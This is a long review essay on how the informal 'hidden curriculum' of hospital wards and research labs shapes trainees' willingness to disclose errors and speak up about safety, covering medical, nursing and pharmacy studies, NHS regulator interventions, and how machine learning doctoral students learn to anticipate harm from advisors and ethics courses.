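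Students from the two universities also gave similar answers about their responsibility to disclose errors. The safety course may have changed how they explained errors without making them more willing to admit one. The local hospitals also had no incident reporting system, so even a student who finished the course convinced that every error should be reported would have had no formal way to report one. A workplace can therefore stop people from acting on a lesson without changing their minds about it.

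### When a workshop makes no visible difference

Formal teaching looks weaker when researchers test skill instead of asking about attitudes. *Learning Through Experience* examined how well residents disclosed errors and how formal and informal training had influenced them. Wong, one of the researchers, said in Relias Media's *Study: Residents Want to Be Involved in Error Disclosure* that the team had hoped to find better skills among residents who had attended a disclosure workshop, but it did not find them. Wong called this "more disappointing than surprising", because the workshop had lasted only half a day.

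The team then interviewed nine residents in internal medicine, paediatrics and orthopaedic surgery about how they had learned to disclose errors. The residents valued the example of senior doctors, discussions after an error, and support from other residents. They also thought that a strong local safety culture made disclosure easier.

This result and Martinez's could both be right. A lecture may persuade a resident that patients deserve the truth, but explaining a mistake to a frightened family takes practice. The residents may also have learned little from the workshop, so the result doesn't show that the wards undid it. To show that, researchers would need to find that residents' skills had improved immediately after the workshop and that the improvement had disappeared after several months at work.

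Some trainees keep their good intentions but fail to act on them. For *How do we learn about error?*, Browne, Crone and O'Connor (2023) surveyed urology trainees, who described why they had not disclosed errors they had intended to disclose. Their programme included formal communication training throughout, but they still felt they had not learned enough about disclosure. So the trainees may have needed better teaching as well as a more open workplace.

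Etchegaray, Gallagher and colleagues suggest that doctors in a unit with a positive safety culture may get more opportunities to use what they learned in a course. For example, a senior doctor might invite a resident to help disclose an error, and the resident would then practise the skill and remember it. In a secretive unit, the same resident might never be in the room when anyone tells a patient about a mistake. If this is right, the effect of the training depends partly on the workplace, and adding the two effects together, as in the table, would be misleading.

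### Do students become less willing to report?

If working on wards weakens good attitudes, students should become less willing to report errors as training progresses. In *Patient Safety in the Eyes of Aspiring Healthcare Professionals*, Tocco Tussardi, Benoni and colleagues (2021) reviewed 31 studies of students' and young professionals' attitudes, 16 of which compared people in different years of study. Attitudes were more positive in later years in five of these 16 studies and in earlier years in three. Another three had mixed results, and five found no significant association.

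In the clearest example of lower scores in later years, Kiesewetter and colleagues found that final-year medical students were less confident about reporting errors than students in the first five years. By contrast, AlOlayan and colleagues found that scores on several safety topics rose between the fourth year and the internship. Overall, more studies found improvement than decline. This count gives a small survey as much weight as a large one, and the studies measured different attitudes, but the result would still be odd if training generally eroded attitudes to safety.

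Tocco Tussardi and colleagues suggested that students might become more aware that reporting matters while losing confidence that they can do it. This seems plausible, and would explain some of the disagreement between studies. A student might learn in a course that reports prevent harm and learn on the ward that reporting annoys people. Scores would then improve on questions about the value of reporting and decline on questions about comfort with reporting.

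The evidence that students become less willing to report errors as they advance can be weaker than a paper's discussion suggests. In *Medical Students' Insights Towards Patient Safety*, Alshahrani, Alswaidan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 301 medical students in Riyadh. They described this decline in their discussion and suggested that fear of the hierarchy and bad role models might be responsible. But their results compared age groups, and the only topic that differed significantly between them was the importance of teaching patient safety, not confidence about reporting. Older students rated that teaching as more important.

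Even a large and reliable difference between year groups would not prove erosion, because the first-year and final-year students are different people. Suppose a medical school introduces a good safety course for first-year students in 2024 and surveys the whole school at the end of 2026. Only students in the first three years will have taken the course. The older students may well be less willing to report, even if nobody's attitude has changed since they arrived.

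The same question can also mean different things to students at different stages. One item on the Gaza questionnaire was whether students would feel comfortable reporting their own errors "no matter how serious the outcome had been". First-year students who have never treated a patient can easily agree. Final-year students may have watched a colleague go through an investigation, and may be answering more realistically without having changed their view. Their lower score might reflect a better prediction of their behaviour rather than a decline in honesty.

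Even if individual students did become less willing, the example of senior doctors might not be the cause. By then the students are also closer to applying for jobs, and perhaps more tired. Conversely, when attitudes improve, good formal teaching in the later years could be hiding the damage done by a bad ward.

A more convincing study would question the same students before and during their first placement, and compare them with classmates whose placements start later. If willingness fell only among those who had started, the placements would be the likely cause. If it fell further on wards where staff hid their errors, the case for the hidden curriculum would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to record what students did about real errors, because a change in an attitude score may not affect safety.

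### When the workplace fills gaps in the course

Some British pharmacy students had nearly the opposite experience to the one assumed so far, in which the classroom teaches safety well and the workplace may spoil it. In *The Role of Hidden Curriculum in Teaching Pharmacy Students About Patient Safety*, Bradley, Steven and Ashcroft (2011) reported on the pharmacy courses in the larger project that had also covered medicine, nursing and physiotherapy. They analysed the curricula of three pharmacy schools. At two of them, they also observed ten teaching sessions and hospital visits, and held 11 focus groups with 44 students, graduates and teachers.

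The official courses concentrated first on checking prescriptions accurately, then on more complex decisions about patients' medicines. They didn't cover how to report incidents and learn from them, how to find the underlying causes of an error, or how to build a safety culture. Because the courses also gave students little time in hospitals or pharmacies, many arranged their own work experience in holidays and at weekends.

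Students said this work was crucial to what they learned about safety. They learned, for example, that a tidy dispensary matters because the label for one medicine can stick to another. They saw how workload and distractions cause errors, and watched pharmacists correct mistakes in prescriptions. Some even found it useful to see poor practice or make an error themselves, because it made them think about what they would do next time. From the classroom, they remembered the stories told by lecturers who still worked as pharmacists.

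The workplace did not always set a good example. On visits to one hospital, the pharmacist accompanying the students repeatedly failed to use hand gel when entering or leaving the wards, and the students did not use it either. At the other hospital, students used it routinely. The researchers observed only four hospital visits, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the larger studies of hand hygiene.

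Bradley and colleagues did not observe the students' work experience and had no evidence that more of it would make them safer pharmacists. Students who spend their holidays working in a pharmacy are also likely to speak well of it. But the study gives reason not to treat every informal lesson as a threat to formal ones. If a school had responded to the hidden curriculum by keeping these students away from practice, they would have known much less about why errors happen.

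### Is the idea too vague to test?

Bradley and colleagues called this work experience part of a hidden curriculum partly because the universities did not organise it or know what students learned from it. Hafferty used the term more narrowly. He would class a pharmacist explaining to a student why labels get mixed up as informal teaching.

Such differences are common. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 197 articles on the hidden curriculum in medical education. Of these, 41 (21%) did not define the term directly, and another 33 (17%) did not distinguish between "hidden" and "informal". Depending on the article, the term could mean the influence of an organisation's structure, what people learn from one another, anything outside formal teaching, or lessons that nobody intended. Only 12 of the articles were quantitative studies, while 71 were perspective pieces. The most often used questionnaires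 measured whether care was patient-centred, which is not the same as whether it was safe.

A broad definition of the hidden curriculum makes it difficult to test whether it overrides the classroom. If it includes everything students learn outside official courses, it will almost certainly influence them more than one lecture on disclosure, so finding that it does would tell us little. The idea is also hard to disprove, because researchers can attribute good behavior to a beneficial hidden curriculum and bad behavior to a harmful one.

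Lawrence's team was partly responding to MacLeod, who had suggested in 2014 that it might be time to retire the term "hidden curriculum". *A Rose by Other Names* (Hafferty and Martimianakis, 2018), a reply to the review, summarises her objections. MacLeod observed that a once radical idea had become commonplace, and questioned whether people should call something hidden when they can easily recognise it. She also thought there were many hidden curricula rather than one. Her most important worry was that the label might let people disown responsibility for addressing the practices it described.

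Hafferty and Martimianakis accepted all of these points but did not think researchers should give up the term or limit themselves to a narrower set of concepts. They said the idea had never implied a single hidden curriculum, and that anyone who understood it would expect hidden curricula to vary between places and over time. They agreed that researchers should define what they are examining, but the review's conclusions had led them to expect worse, and they were encouraged that only 21% of the articles had failed to do so.

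They also argued that a variety of terms can be useful. Hafferty had kept a list of the names he came across, and by then it included 9 for the formal curriculum and 29 for everything else. He and Martimianakis saw no real differences among the 9, but substantial ones among the 29. For example, Ginsburg and colleagues had studied how a "disavowed curriculum" influenced students' reasoning in professionally difficult situations. The review missed this study because its only search terms were "hidden", "implicit" and "informal".

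Useful evidence can also come from researchers who don't mention a curriculum. Hafferty and Martimianakis cite a national survey by Campbell and colleagues, in which doctors generally agreed with proposed professional norms but did not always report following them. Nursing researchers have long studied a similar "theory–practice gap". The phrase "hidden curriculum" seems to be slightly older than Jackson's book, since Hafferty and Martimianakis trace it to a 1965 report by Fred Strodtbeck on middle-class homes.

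This is a good defence of using the term to decide where to look, but it is less convincing as a defence of sweeping claims about the hidden curriculum's power, because a general framework can't be tested the way a specific prediction can. Martinez and colleagues mostly avoided this difficulty by asking how often trainees had seen good and bad responses to errors, so their results can be interpreted without the term.

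A better definition does less to answer MacLeod's worry about responsibility. If 39% of surgical residents have seen colleagues treated harshly for errors, the practice is hardly hidden from people who work in surgery. Hafferty and Martimianakis shared her concern that the label "hidden curriculum" could make a practice seem untouchable, and asked who has the power to put something off limits and who benefits. In a surgical department, the people best able to stop the harsh treatment may also be responsible for it.

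## What has been tried to bring practice into line with teaching?

Senior doctors can do more than students to change how a department treats errors, but researchers who want more people to speak up have mostly tested training for those who stay silent. Such training is easier to arrange because a medical school controls its timetable but not the wards. Some hospitals have tried to change how senior doctors behave or how managers respond to concerns. In Britain, outside bodies can remove trainees from a department that doesn't improve.

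### Preparing students for bad examples

*Harnessing the hidden curriculum* (2015), by Holmes and colleagues, proposes four steps to help medical students resist the unprofessional habits they see in supervisors when they move from the classroom to the wards. In priming, teachers tell students about the hidden curriculum and ask them to consider why they might conform to it. In noticing, students watch for moments of pressure on the ward and for their own motives and actions in those moments. In processing, students analyse these experiences together with a teacher's guidance. In choosing, teachers support students in acting like the doctors they hope to become.

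Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose but is not harmed, and the senior doctor says no incident report is needed. A primed student might notice that she agreed at once because this doctor will grade her. When she describes this to her group, she might find that several classmates have done the same, and together they might work out why the report matters for the next patient. Next time, she could offer to fill in the report herself.

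Priming might also teach students to look for what a senior doctor leaves out, since a few students in Poeppelman's video study copied the omissions. But Holmes and colleagues only proposed the steps and reported no results from trying them. A student could also complete the first three steps and then choose to stay silent because she now understands how speaking up might harm her.

### Practising what to say

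In a simulation, researchers can watch whether people object. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a randomised experiment at the Center for Medical Simulation in Boston with 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists from five local institutions, all attending a compulsory course on managing crises. The course included a simulated case and a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. In the experiment, 35 participants took the workshop before the case and 36 took it afterwards.

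Three problems in the case called for someone to speak up. One came from a surgeon, one from a nurse and one from another anaesthesiologist. The researchers analysed the videos and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems.

When the participants discussed afterwards what had held them back, they most often mentioned uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about other members of the team, familiarity with the person, respect for that person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. Familiarity was also among the things they said had helped, along with a second opinion and a set formula for speaking up. Knowing a colleague well can make correcting them easier or more embarrassing. A workshop can teach a formula but can't do much about the repercussions.

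The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If half of the untrained group had spoken up about a problem, the workshop would have had to raise that figure to about 80% for a study of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. A surgeon's remarks made a bigger difference than that in the 2014 trial with medical students, though the mistake in that trial was unusually clear.

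Training may do more for junior doctors, who have had less practice. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (2014), a review by Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, found two studies in which interns and residents improved their speaking-up behaviour after training. In three other studies, more participants felt confident about speaking up afterwards.

Two South Korean studies tested training in virtual reality. Hur, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, compared 18 new nurses who practised with a headset to 18 who had a lecture, a video and a discussion. Both groups learned the same techniques, including the two-challenge rule, under which a nurse repeats a first warning if it gets no response, and CUS, a reminder to say that you are concerned, that you are uncomfortable, and that this is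 a safety issue.

Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety*, studied 56 final-year nursing students. At one university, 28 students worked alone through virtual scenarios in which the patient stayed safe only if the student recognised the problem and spoke up. The other 28, at a different university, discussed scenarios in small groups. The table shows what each study measured and who judged it.

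| People trained | Outcome | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists | Speaking up in a simulated case | Researchers, from video | No significant difference |
| New nurses | Clarity of communication | The nurses | Improved in both groups, with no significant difference |
| New nurses | Attitudes to working with doctors | The nurses | Improved more with virtual reality |
| New nurses | Errors and near misses, six weeks later | The nurses | No significant difference |
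| Nursing students | Speaking up | The students | Improved in both groups, with no significant difference |
| Nursing students | Confidence in clinical decisions and sense of control over safety | The students | Improved more with discussion |
| Nursing students | Safety tasks, such as checking a patient's identity | The students | Improved more with discussion |

Only the Boston researchers compared behaviour they had observed themselves. Hur and colleagues measured clarity with a scale designed for an observer, but the nurses scored themselves. The study's count of errors is also hard to interpret, because a nurse who gets better at spotting near misses may report more of them while giving safer care.

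Neither virtual reality study had an untrained group, so the improvements that both groups reported might only show that people rate themselves more highly after a course. Neither study assigned individuals at random. Hur and colleagues' virtual reality programme lasted 200 minutes, compared with 110 for the conventional one, so the extra time may explain its advantage in attitudes.

Jeong and Kim see it as an advantage that students in virtual reality can practise without social pressure. This may well help them learn what to say, but it leaves out a risk they face with real doctors, who can write them a bad reference.

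### Does training burden the wrong people?

Some critics think speaking-up training asks the people with the least power to take the greatest risk. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026) see this as one reason such training has so little lasting effect. They interviewed 17 healthcare professionals in Dubai and analysed the language the interviewees used to explain why they spoke up or stayed silent. Some described speaking up as loyalty to their country, others as a moral duty or a skill that comes with experience. Residents were the most likely to describe it as a threat to their professional survival, which the researchers call "self-combustion". One junior doctor said, "If I speak up, I don't know who will support me."

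Guraya and colleagues argue that communication skills don't remove this danger. A resident can phrase a concern perfectly and still offend a doctor whose good assessment they need. They also caution against relying on psychological safety, because a raised eyebrow may be enough to undo it.

The paper's title echoes a junior doctor who said that failing to do what is right for patients would "eat you up". The same doctor described keeping quiet because she and her colleagues had nearly finished their training. A course on why speaking up matters would probably not have persuaded her to speak up, because she already believed it mattered.

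Only six of the 17 participants were in the first five years of their careers, and all had volunteered. The researchers studied how people talked about speaking up but did not observe whether they did it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some residents consider skills training irrelevant, but they do not show how many do.

Guraya and colleagues also cite several reviews of attempts to get staff to speak up, and describe the gains as modest, uneven and hard to sustain. In one of these reviews, *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) noted a shortage of research on how to improve psychological safety. Uneven results could mean that the training was poor, or that it was good but people couldn't use it where they worked. These explanations call for different remedies, and averaging results across many kinds of programme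 won't show which is right.

*Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a study of staff at seven hospitals, makes a similar criticism. The researchers concluded that hospitals seem to disempower staff by encouraging victims of abuse to come forward while failing to act on the abuse. But they thought staff with more autonomy and better psychosocial skills might find it easier to speak up. They suggested that hospitals give the most vulnerable employees both the training and the working conditions that only some staff enjoy.

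There is a good case for training even in a bad workplace. Many trainees don't know how to report an error or raise a concern, and Martinez and colleagues linked training to better attitudes even after allowing for bad role models. Trainees also need to be able to speak up before the hospital's culture improves, because one of them may be the only person who notices that a patient is about to get the wrong drug.

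Wu and Busch (2019), in *Patient safety*, accept that the hidden curriculum undermines classroom teaching, but still want schools to do more of it. They cite a 10-hour course at Johns Hopkins, where Wu works, that improved first-year students' knowledge and attitudes. The university later added a three-day course for students about to start on the wards. Wu and Busch also call for better leadership, support for teachers and good role models. The criticism about burden applies most strongly to a hospital that trains its juniors without making any of these other changes.

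### Changing how senior doctors behave

If a few remarks from a surgeon can determine whether students object, a hospital might gain more by coaching its surgeons than its students. But getting everyone in a department to change their manner for years is much harder than having one surgeon follow a script.

By May 2025, the trauma and orthopaedics department at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals had appointed a "consultant guardian" to flag inappropriate comments and behaviour. It had also introduced bystander training, which teaches people how to respond when they witness such behaviour. NHS England's *Education quality review* (2025) describes both measures, based on what trainees and their teachers told visiting reviewers that month. A guardian takes some of the burden of speaking up off trainees, because a consultant usually risks less by correcting another consultant than a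 trainee does.

Trainees in that department said their consultants were supportive, and one in general surgery thought consultants had become more aware of the need to be kind. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the guardian helped, because the hospital was making many other changes at the time under pressure from the doctors' regulator.

Managers may also affect whether nurses speak up. Abousoliman and Elgamal (2026), in *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, surveyed 288 nurses at 13 hospitals in Port Said, Egypt. Nurses who thought their immediate manager would confront unsafe practice, even at some personal risk, said they spoke up more often. Such managers may encourage nurses to speak up, or nurses who often raise concerns may get more chances to see their managers act on them. To separate these explanations, a study would have to change how managers behave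 and measure whether nurses then spoke up more.

### Someone else to call

Better manners among senior doctors won't help if one of them ignores a warning. At a hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, to a patient whose heart tracing showed it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and warned the cardiologist emphatically, as any speaking-up course would ask them to do, but the cardiologist insisted. The patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

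Reviewers decided that the root cause was that nurses had no clear way to take their concern to someone above the cardiologist. The hospital then introduced a list of senior people, including the chief medical officer, whom staff could phone immediately (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*). About a year later, the researchers began surveying the nursing staff. They analysed 128 replies, from about 9% of those invited.

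Of the 89 respondents who had worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient, 48 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond that clinician and their own supervisor. This is a much more practical obstacle than fear, and it affected experienced staff as well as new ones. The list had not fully removed this obstacle. About a quarter of respondents had used the list, and 46% agreed that it had made them more confident about reporting concerns, but 47% were unsure how to use it. The copies displayed at the nursing stations did not include the phone numbers, which only supervisors carried.

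Sur, Besa and colleagues measured awareness and confidence, but not how often staff used the list or whether a call ever stopped a dangerous decision. Staff who cared about safety may also have been more likely to reply. One good reaction can teach staff that it is safe to speak. One respondent, who always feared retaliation, wrote that a recent concern had brought none and that this "makes me trust this provider more".

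A list like this also has to be accurate. Trainees in medicine at the Norfolk hospital said the switchboard lacked the right details for the on-call consultant about 30% of the time, so they had to ring the head of the department instead. A trainee who is already nervous about disturbing a consultant might reasonably give up before making that second call.

### Just culture and answers to reports

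A just-culture policy is meant to make staff less afraid of what will happen after an error. In Abousoliman and Elgamal's survey, nurses who saw their hospital as fair and willing to learn from errors were much more likely to feel psychologically safe. But a just culture was only weakly linked to speaking up, and psychological safety had no significant link to it.

A fair response to errors may help people admit their own mistakes more than it helps them challenge someone else's. A nurse might trust the hospital not to punish an honest slip and still dread arguing with a surgeon. The survey also asked about nurses' perceptions of their hospital, and those perceptions may have had little to do with its written policies.

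Departments run by the same managers can respond to errors very differently. NHS England's *Education quality review* (2025) of Mid and South Essex, the public body that runs Basildon University Hospital and two others, included interviews with trainees in several departments. Anaesthetics trainees at Basildon described a culture of blame. After a patient received the wrong drug, they said, a consultant had blamed a trainee for not winding the label round the syringe in a spiral. In a just culture, people would first ask why the drugs were so easy to confuse. But trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology at the same hospital praised the opportunity to learn from adverse events, and felt that people generally dealt with their concerns.

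At Southend, another of the three hospitals, management encouraged staff to file incident reports, but some consultants discouraged it. Trainees could also file "exception reports" when they worked beyond their hours, but some were reluctant because earlier reports had changed nothing.

In Norfolk, by contrast, trainees said the hospital had acted on exception reports, and felt this had made night staffing safer. Some still had their reports rejected because the service was too busy. We would expect this difference if people report more when they see results, but the two hospitals differed in many other ways. Exception reports are also mainly about working conditions, so trainees may find them easier to file than reports of their own errors.

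A hospital can have all the recommended systems for raising concerns while many of its students don't know how to use them. Student midwives in the Essex hospitals feared raising concerns and did not always hear back when they did. Most had never heard of the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, a person staff can approach with a concern, and did not know how to file an incident report.

### When the regulator steps in

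The General Medical Council can put more pressure on British hospitals than safety lecturers can, because it approves the places where doctors train. When it finds serious problems, it can put a department under "enhanced monitoring", which brings closer scrutiny and visits. If that fails, it can attach conditions to the department's approval or remove its trainees. Hospitals rely on trainees to treat patients, so the threat of losing them gives managers a strong reason to care how senior doctors behave.

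Trainees in Basildon's anaesthetics department had tried speaking up. They told NHS England's reviewers that one trainee had warned a consultant who was about to give the wrong drug, but the consultant gave it anyway. Someone had also complained that partly used syringes were being kept for possible later use, but this was still happening a year later. The trainees found the hospital's directors kind when they raised concerns, but saw no change. Most of the incidents they had witnessed involved the same consultant, and they had not reported these inside the hospital because they expected to be treated rudely and blamed.

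These trainees considered only the simulation part of their training good enough. They feared that in the rest of it they were "learning improper practice", which is close to Hafferty's point about what students learn from the places where they train. Their trainers saw the department quite differently, and disagreed with them about how well structured the teaching was, for example.

NHS England moved the trainees to other hospitals in the group in May 2025, the same month as the visit, and the GMC began enhanced monitoring in July. In January 2026, according to its *Doctors urged to share workplace learning and culture experiences*, the GMC imposed conditions the department had to meet before trainees could return. The department had to provide enough qualified supervisors and protect trainees from sexual misconduct, misogyny and undermining behaviour. It also had to create a culture in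 which trainees could raise concerns without fear, and name an executive responsible for the improvements. These conditions make the hospital responsible for whether trainees can speak up, which a communication course can't do.

Removing trainees protects them and stops them from learning bad habits there, but the patients and consultants remain. NHS England expected other teams and regulators to follow up the remaining risks to patients. Trainees who speak frankly to reviewers may also be moved to a different hospital a few weeks later, which some might see as a reason to say less.

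The Norfolk hospital kept its trainees, but in November 2024 the GMC imposed conditions on its medicine and surgery departments. The GMC had put the hospital under enhanced monitoring in December 2022, and two years later trainees in both departments were still reporting racist and misogynistic behaviour and problems with supervision and handovers. The BBC's *GMC takes action to 'protect' hospital's trainees* reported that one condition was for every rota to have enough suitably qualified staff.

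When reviewers returned just over five months later, they met 114 trainees and 97 of their teachers. Most trainees who described the culture in surgery thought it had improved, and one felt able to raise concerns without fear of repercussions. Trainees could now raise concerns through an anonymous form. But in vascular surgery, senior staff still shouted at trainees and told them to leave the operating theatre. Some trainees had complained about jokes and comments on race, sexuality and gender identity, and did not feel anyone had acted.

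The conditions may have helped, since two years of monitoring had not solved the problems. But the hospital had also hired more staff for some shifts, and the reviewers relied on what people told them. Improvements can also be timed for a visit. Radiology trainees at Broomfield, the third hospital in the Essex group, said that earlier improvements had faded after inspections. Much of the teaching had been added to the rota only in the three months before this visit, partly because the reviewers were coming. Similarly, the hospital staff in Toronto cleaned their hands far more often in front of auditors.

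Other hospitals have lost trainees. NHS England moved 11 junior surgical trainees out of one department at Barnet Hospital in London after reports of bullying and what HSJ, a health policy magazine, called a "culture of fear". At Weston General Hospital in south-west England, the GMC began enhanced monitoring in 2015 because some trainees had to work beyond their competence. It later imposed conditions on three departments, and in 2021 first-year doctors moved to a hospital in Bristol.

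The General Medical Council (GMC) stopped monitoring medical departments at Weston General Hospital only after the hospital had hired more consultants and found better ways to get feedback from trainees. Wells (2026) reported the decision in March 2026 in *GMC removes Weston General Hospital from enhanced monitoring*. The monitoring had lasted long enough for a student who entered medical school when it began to have graduated and treated patients for several years.

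## What do machine learning students learn about safety from research labs?

A doctoral student in machine learning usually joins a lab run by a professor, their advisor, who suggests research topics, comments on drafts and later writes references. Many students also intern in company labs, and some take jobs there when they graduate. They may have learned in an undergraduate ethics course that they should consider the harm their work could do, but in the lab they see whether other researchers do so.

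AI safety usually means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, such as when a system acts against its developers' intentions or helps someone make a weapon. Most research on what computing students learn concerns the ethics and social effects of technology, including privacy, bias and disinformation. These subjects overlap with safety because they all require researchers to ask what could go wrong. But a student could think carefully about privacy and never wonder whether people might lose control of an AI system, so findings about ethics are only indirect evidence of what students learn about safety.

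### Who looks for harm in a university lab?

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed nine doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher and ten professors at ten North American universities. All 20 did applied computer science research, and nine worked mainly in AI or a closely related area. The interviews were about unintended consequences, meaning side effects on society that a technology's creators did not intend. AI safety is only a small part of that topic.

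All 20 said it was important to consider such consequences, and 18 had seen their own research cause some. Yet Do and her colleagues concluded that none of the 20 looked for possible harms as a regular part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They mostly thought about harm when they had to write about it in a grant application, a conference ethics statement, or an application to the institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that protects research participants.

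Several researchers trusted the IRB to catch a project's harms to society, which American rules bar these boards from considering. One thought that the IRB "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of the projects it reviews. Another pointed out that many AI projects never go to an IRB because they have no human participants.

Five of the doctoral students relied on their advisors instead. One assumed that advisors already knew what the consequences might be, because people who spend enough time in the field "get to know those norms implicitly". He added that a new doctoral student usually works one-to-one with an advisor, so there may be nobody else to notice a problem.

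Some senior researchers assumed that students' courses had taught them to deal with ethical problems. Do and colleagues attribute this belief to three "faculty members", but their list of participants describes one of the three as a doctoral student, so it may have been the view of only two professors.

A student and an advisor could let a dangerous project through even if neither is careless. Suppose a student wants to build a system that imitates people's voices. She assumes that her advisor would have objected if fraud were a serious risk, and he assumes that her ethics course taught her to raise such risks, so each takes the other's silence as reassurance. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not compare what students and their own advisors expected of each other.

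Relying on an advisor to spot potential harms sometimes works. One student's advisor turned down a research idea near the start of the student's doctorate because it could have negative uses. Another student said his advisor screened his proposals for consequences the student did not know about. These cases seem to contradict the conclusion that nobody looks for harm in advance, unless it means that nobody has a set procedure for doing so. A student whose advisor rejects an idea and explains why has probably learned more than an ethics statement would teach.

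Not every professor felt able to do this. One new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". The pace of research was another obstacle. An assistant professor in machine learning admitted that researchers tend to move fast and don't want to stop to consider consequences when they could be getting results. An associate professor who studies how people use computers said that AI researchers can go from starting a project to a written paper within three months, though she was describing a neighbouring field and may have been a little unfair to it.

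Students in such a lab can learn that harm doesn't matter without anyone saying so. A doctoral student said that his projects had technical and theoretical hurdles, but that unintended consequences were never treated as a hurdle. People sometimes raised possible harms in lab meetings, but only if somebody happened to think of them. A student who hears about deadlines every week and about misuse twice a year will conclude that misuse matters less, much as medical students draw conclusions from what their teachers leave out.

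Students can also teach their seniors. An assistant professor recalled a student who used what they had learned in an ethics class to point out significant ethical problems he had overlooked in a project. So formal teaching can still influence work in a lab, at least when the professor is willing to listen.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of these habits are. The researchers chose people whose work could reach the public, and who should have had more reason than most to think about its effects. People in more theoretical areas may think about the effects of their work even less. But AI has become far more powerful and controversial since these interviews, so labs may now discuss its dangers more.

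A similar gap appeared among researchers who had begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in their own work. Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, surveyed 50 researchers in human–computer interaction and interviewed 16 in late 2023. Most of those who gave their workplace were at universities. The researchers could describe many ethical problems with the models, such as privacy risks and the temptation to trust them too much, but they rarely dealt with these fully in their own projects. They said this was because they had little control over the models, no established practices to follow and more urgent things to do. The study covers the ethics of using AI as a research tool, rather than the safety of the AI that researchers build.

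### Admitting a mistake in print

A researcher who discovers a harm after publishing a paper may find it difficult to warn others. Do and colleagues interviewed two people in this position. Both felt obliged to report what they had found, but they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new research. They also thought reporting it might damage their careers. Another researcher said she looked for warnings in earlier papers on similar work and often found none. Students who learn the field by reading its papers will therefore read much more about successes than about harms that researchers discovered later.

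*Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarises a discussion about how to encourage more openness, held at a 2019 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Participants were interested in "retrospectives", in which researchers describe what they now think was wrong with or missing from their own past papers. Someone worried that publishing mistakes could hurt junior researchers' careers, and the proposed answer was for senior researchers to publish theirs first.

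The worry seems reasonable. Sodhani and colleagues explain that the number of papers a student gets into prestigious conferences affects when they graduate and what jobs they can get afterwards. This gives students a reason to leave out anything that might put off a reviewer. For example, researchers sometimes omit results on datasets where their method did not do well, or show only its most impressive output.

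The workshop was about honest science, not harm, and its organisers listed ethics training among the important topics their report left out. The report also records opinions, and they come from people interested enough in the field's faults to attend. But a student who learns to hide a weak result might also hesitate to publish a safety test that makes the lab's system look bad.

Some advisors try to make the unwritten rules explicit. Shomir Wilson, who studies language processing at Pennsylvania State University, gives his students written guides to what he calls the "hidden curriculum" of research. *Documenting the Unwritten Curriculum of Student Research* describes guides to conferences, scholarly writing, citations and common obstacles. Wilson uses the term for practical knowledge that mentors forget to pass on, which is narrower than Hafferty's meaning. None of the guides he describes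 is about anticipating harm. He isn't necessarily neglecting the subject, because he advises professors to write about whatever other resources don't cover. But a guide for new students would be an easy place to tell them whom to talk to if a project worries them.

### What computing ethics courses achieve

If professors rely on ethics courses to prepare students for the lab, it matters what those courses do. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 29, and 58% were undergraduates.

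The researchers asked whether people had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism, then estimated how this related to their attitudes, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. The table gives the standardised associations. Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, these figures understate the gap between people who had taken a course and those who hadn't. If half of the sample had taken a course, an association of 0.30 would mean that this half scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the other half.

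| Attitude | Association with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to handle ethical issues | 0.30 |
| Belief that colleagues and workplaces respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Belief that software engineers need ethics training | 0.11 |
| Belief that designers should consider social justice and marginalised groups | 0.08 (not significant) |

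People who had taken a course were more confident that they could voice their views on ethical issues, which is what a lab would want from a new student. But they were also more inclined to agree, for example, that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may be teaching students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles. Some of the students' confidence might come from this belief, since a harm seems less daunting to someone who expects to fix it with better code.

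Among 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who felt more capable, and those who had more faith in workplaces, were more likely to say they had done something about it. But people may also become confident because they once raised a concern and it went well. The researchers tested whether courses were related to attitudes, but not whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. They also didn't assign people to courses, so those who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to choose one.

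The benefits of teaching may also fade quickly. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies by Horton and colleagues of ethics modules within ordinary computing courses. After one module, first-year students rated themselves as more interested in ethics and better able to deal with ethical issues. Taking several modules in one term did not raise their confidence more than taking one. Scores fell between terms, but another module could raise them again.

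We would expect scores to fall like this if the rest of a student's training taught that ethics was unimportant, but also if students forgot the material, as they forget much of what they learn for an exam. In either case, when a professor relies on a course that a doctoral student took four years ago, very little of what the student learned may remain.

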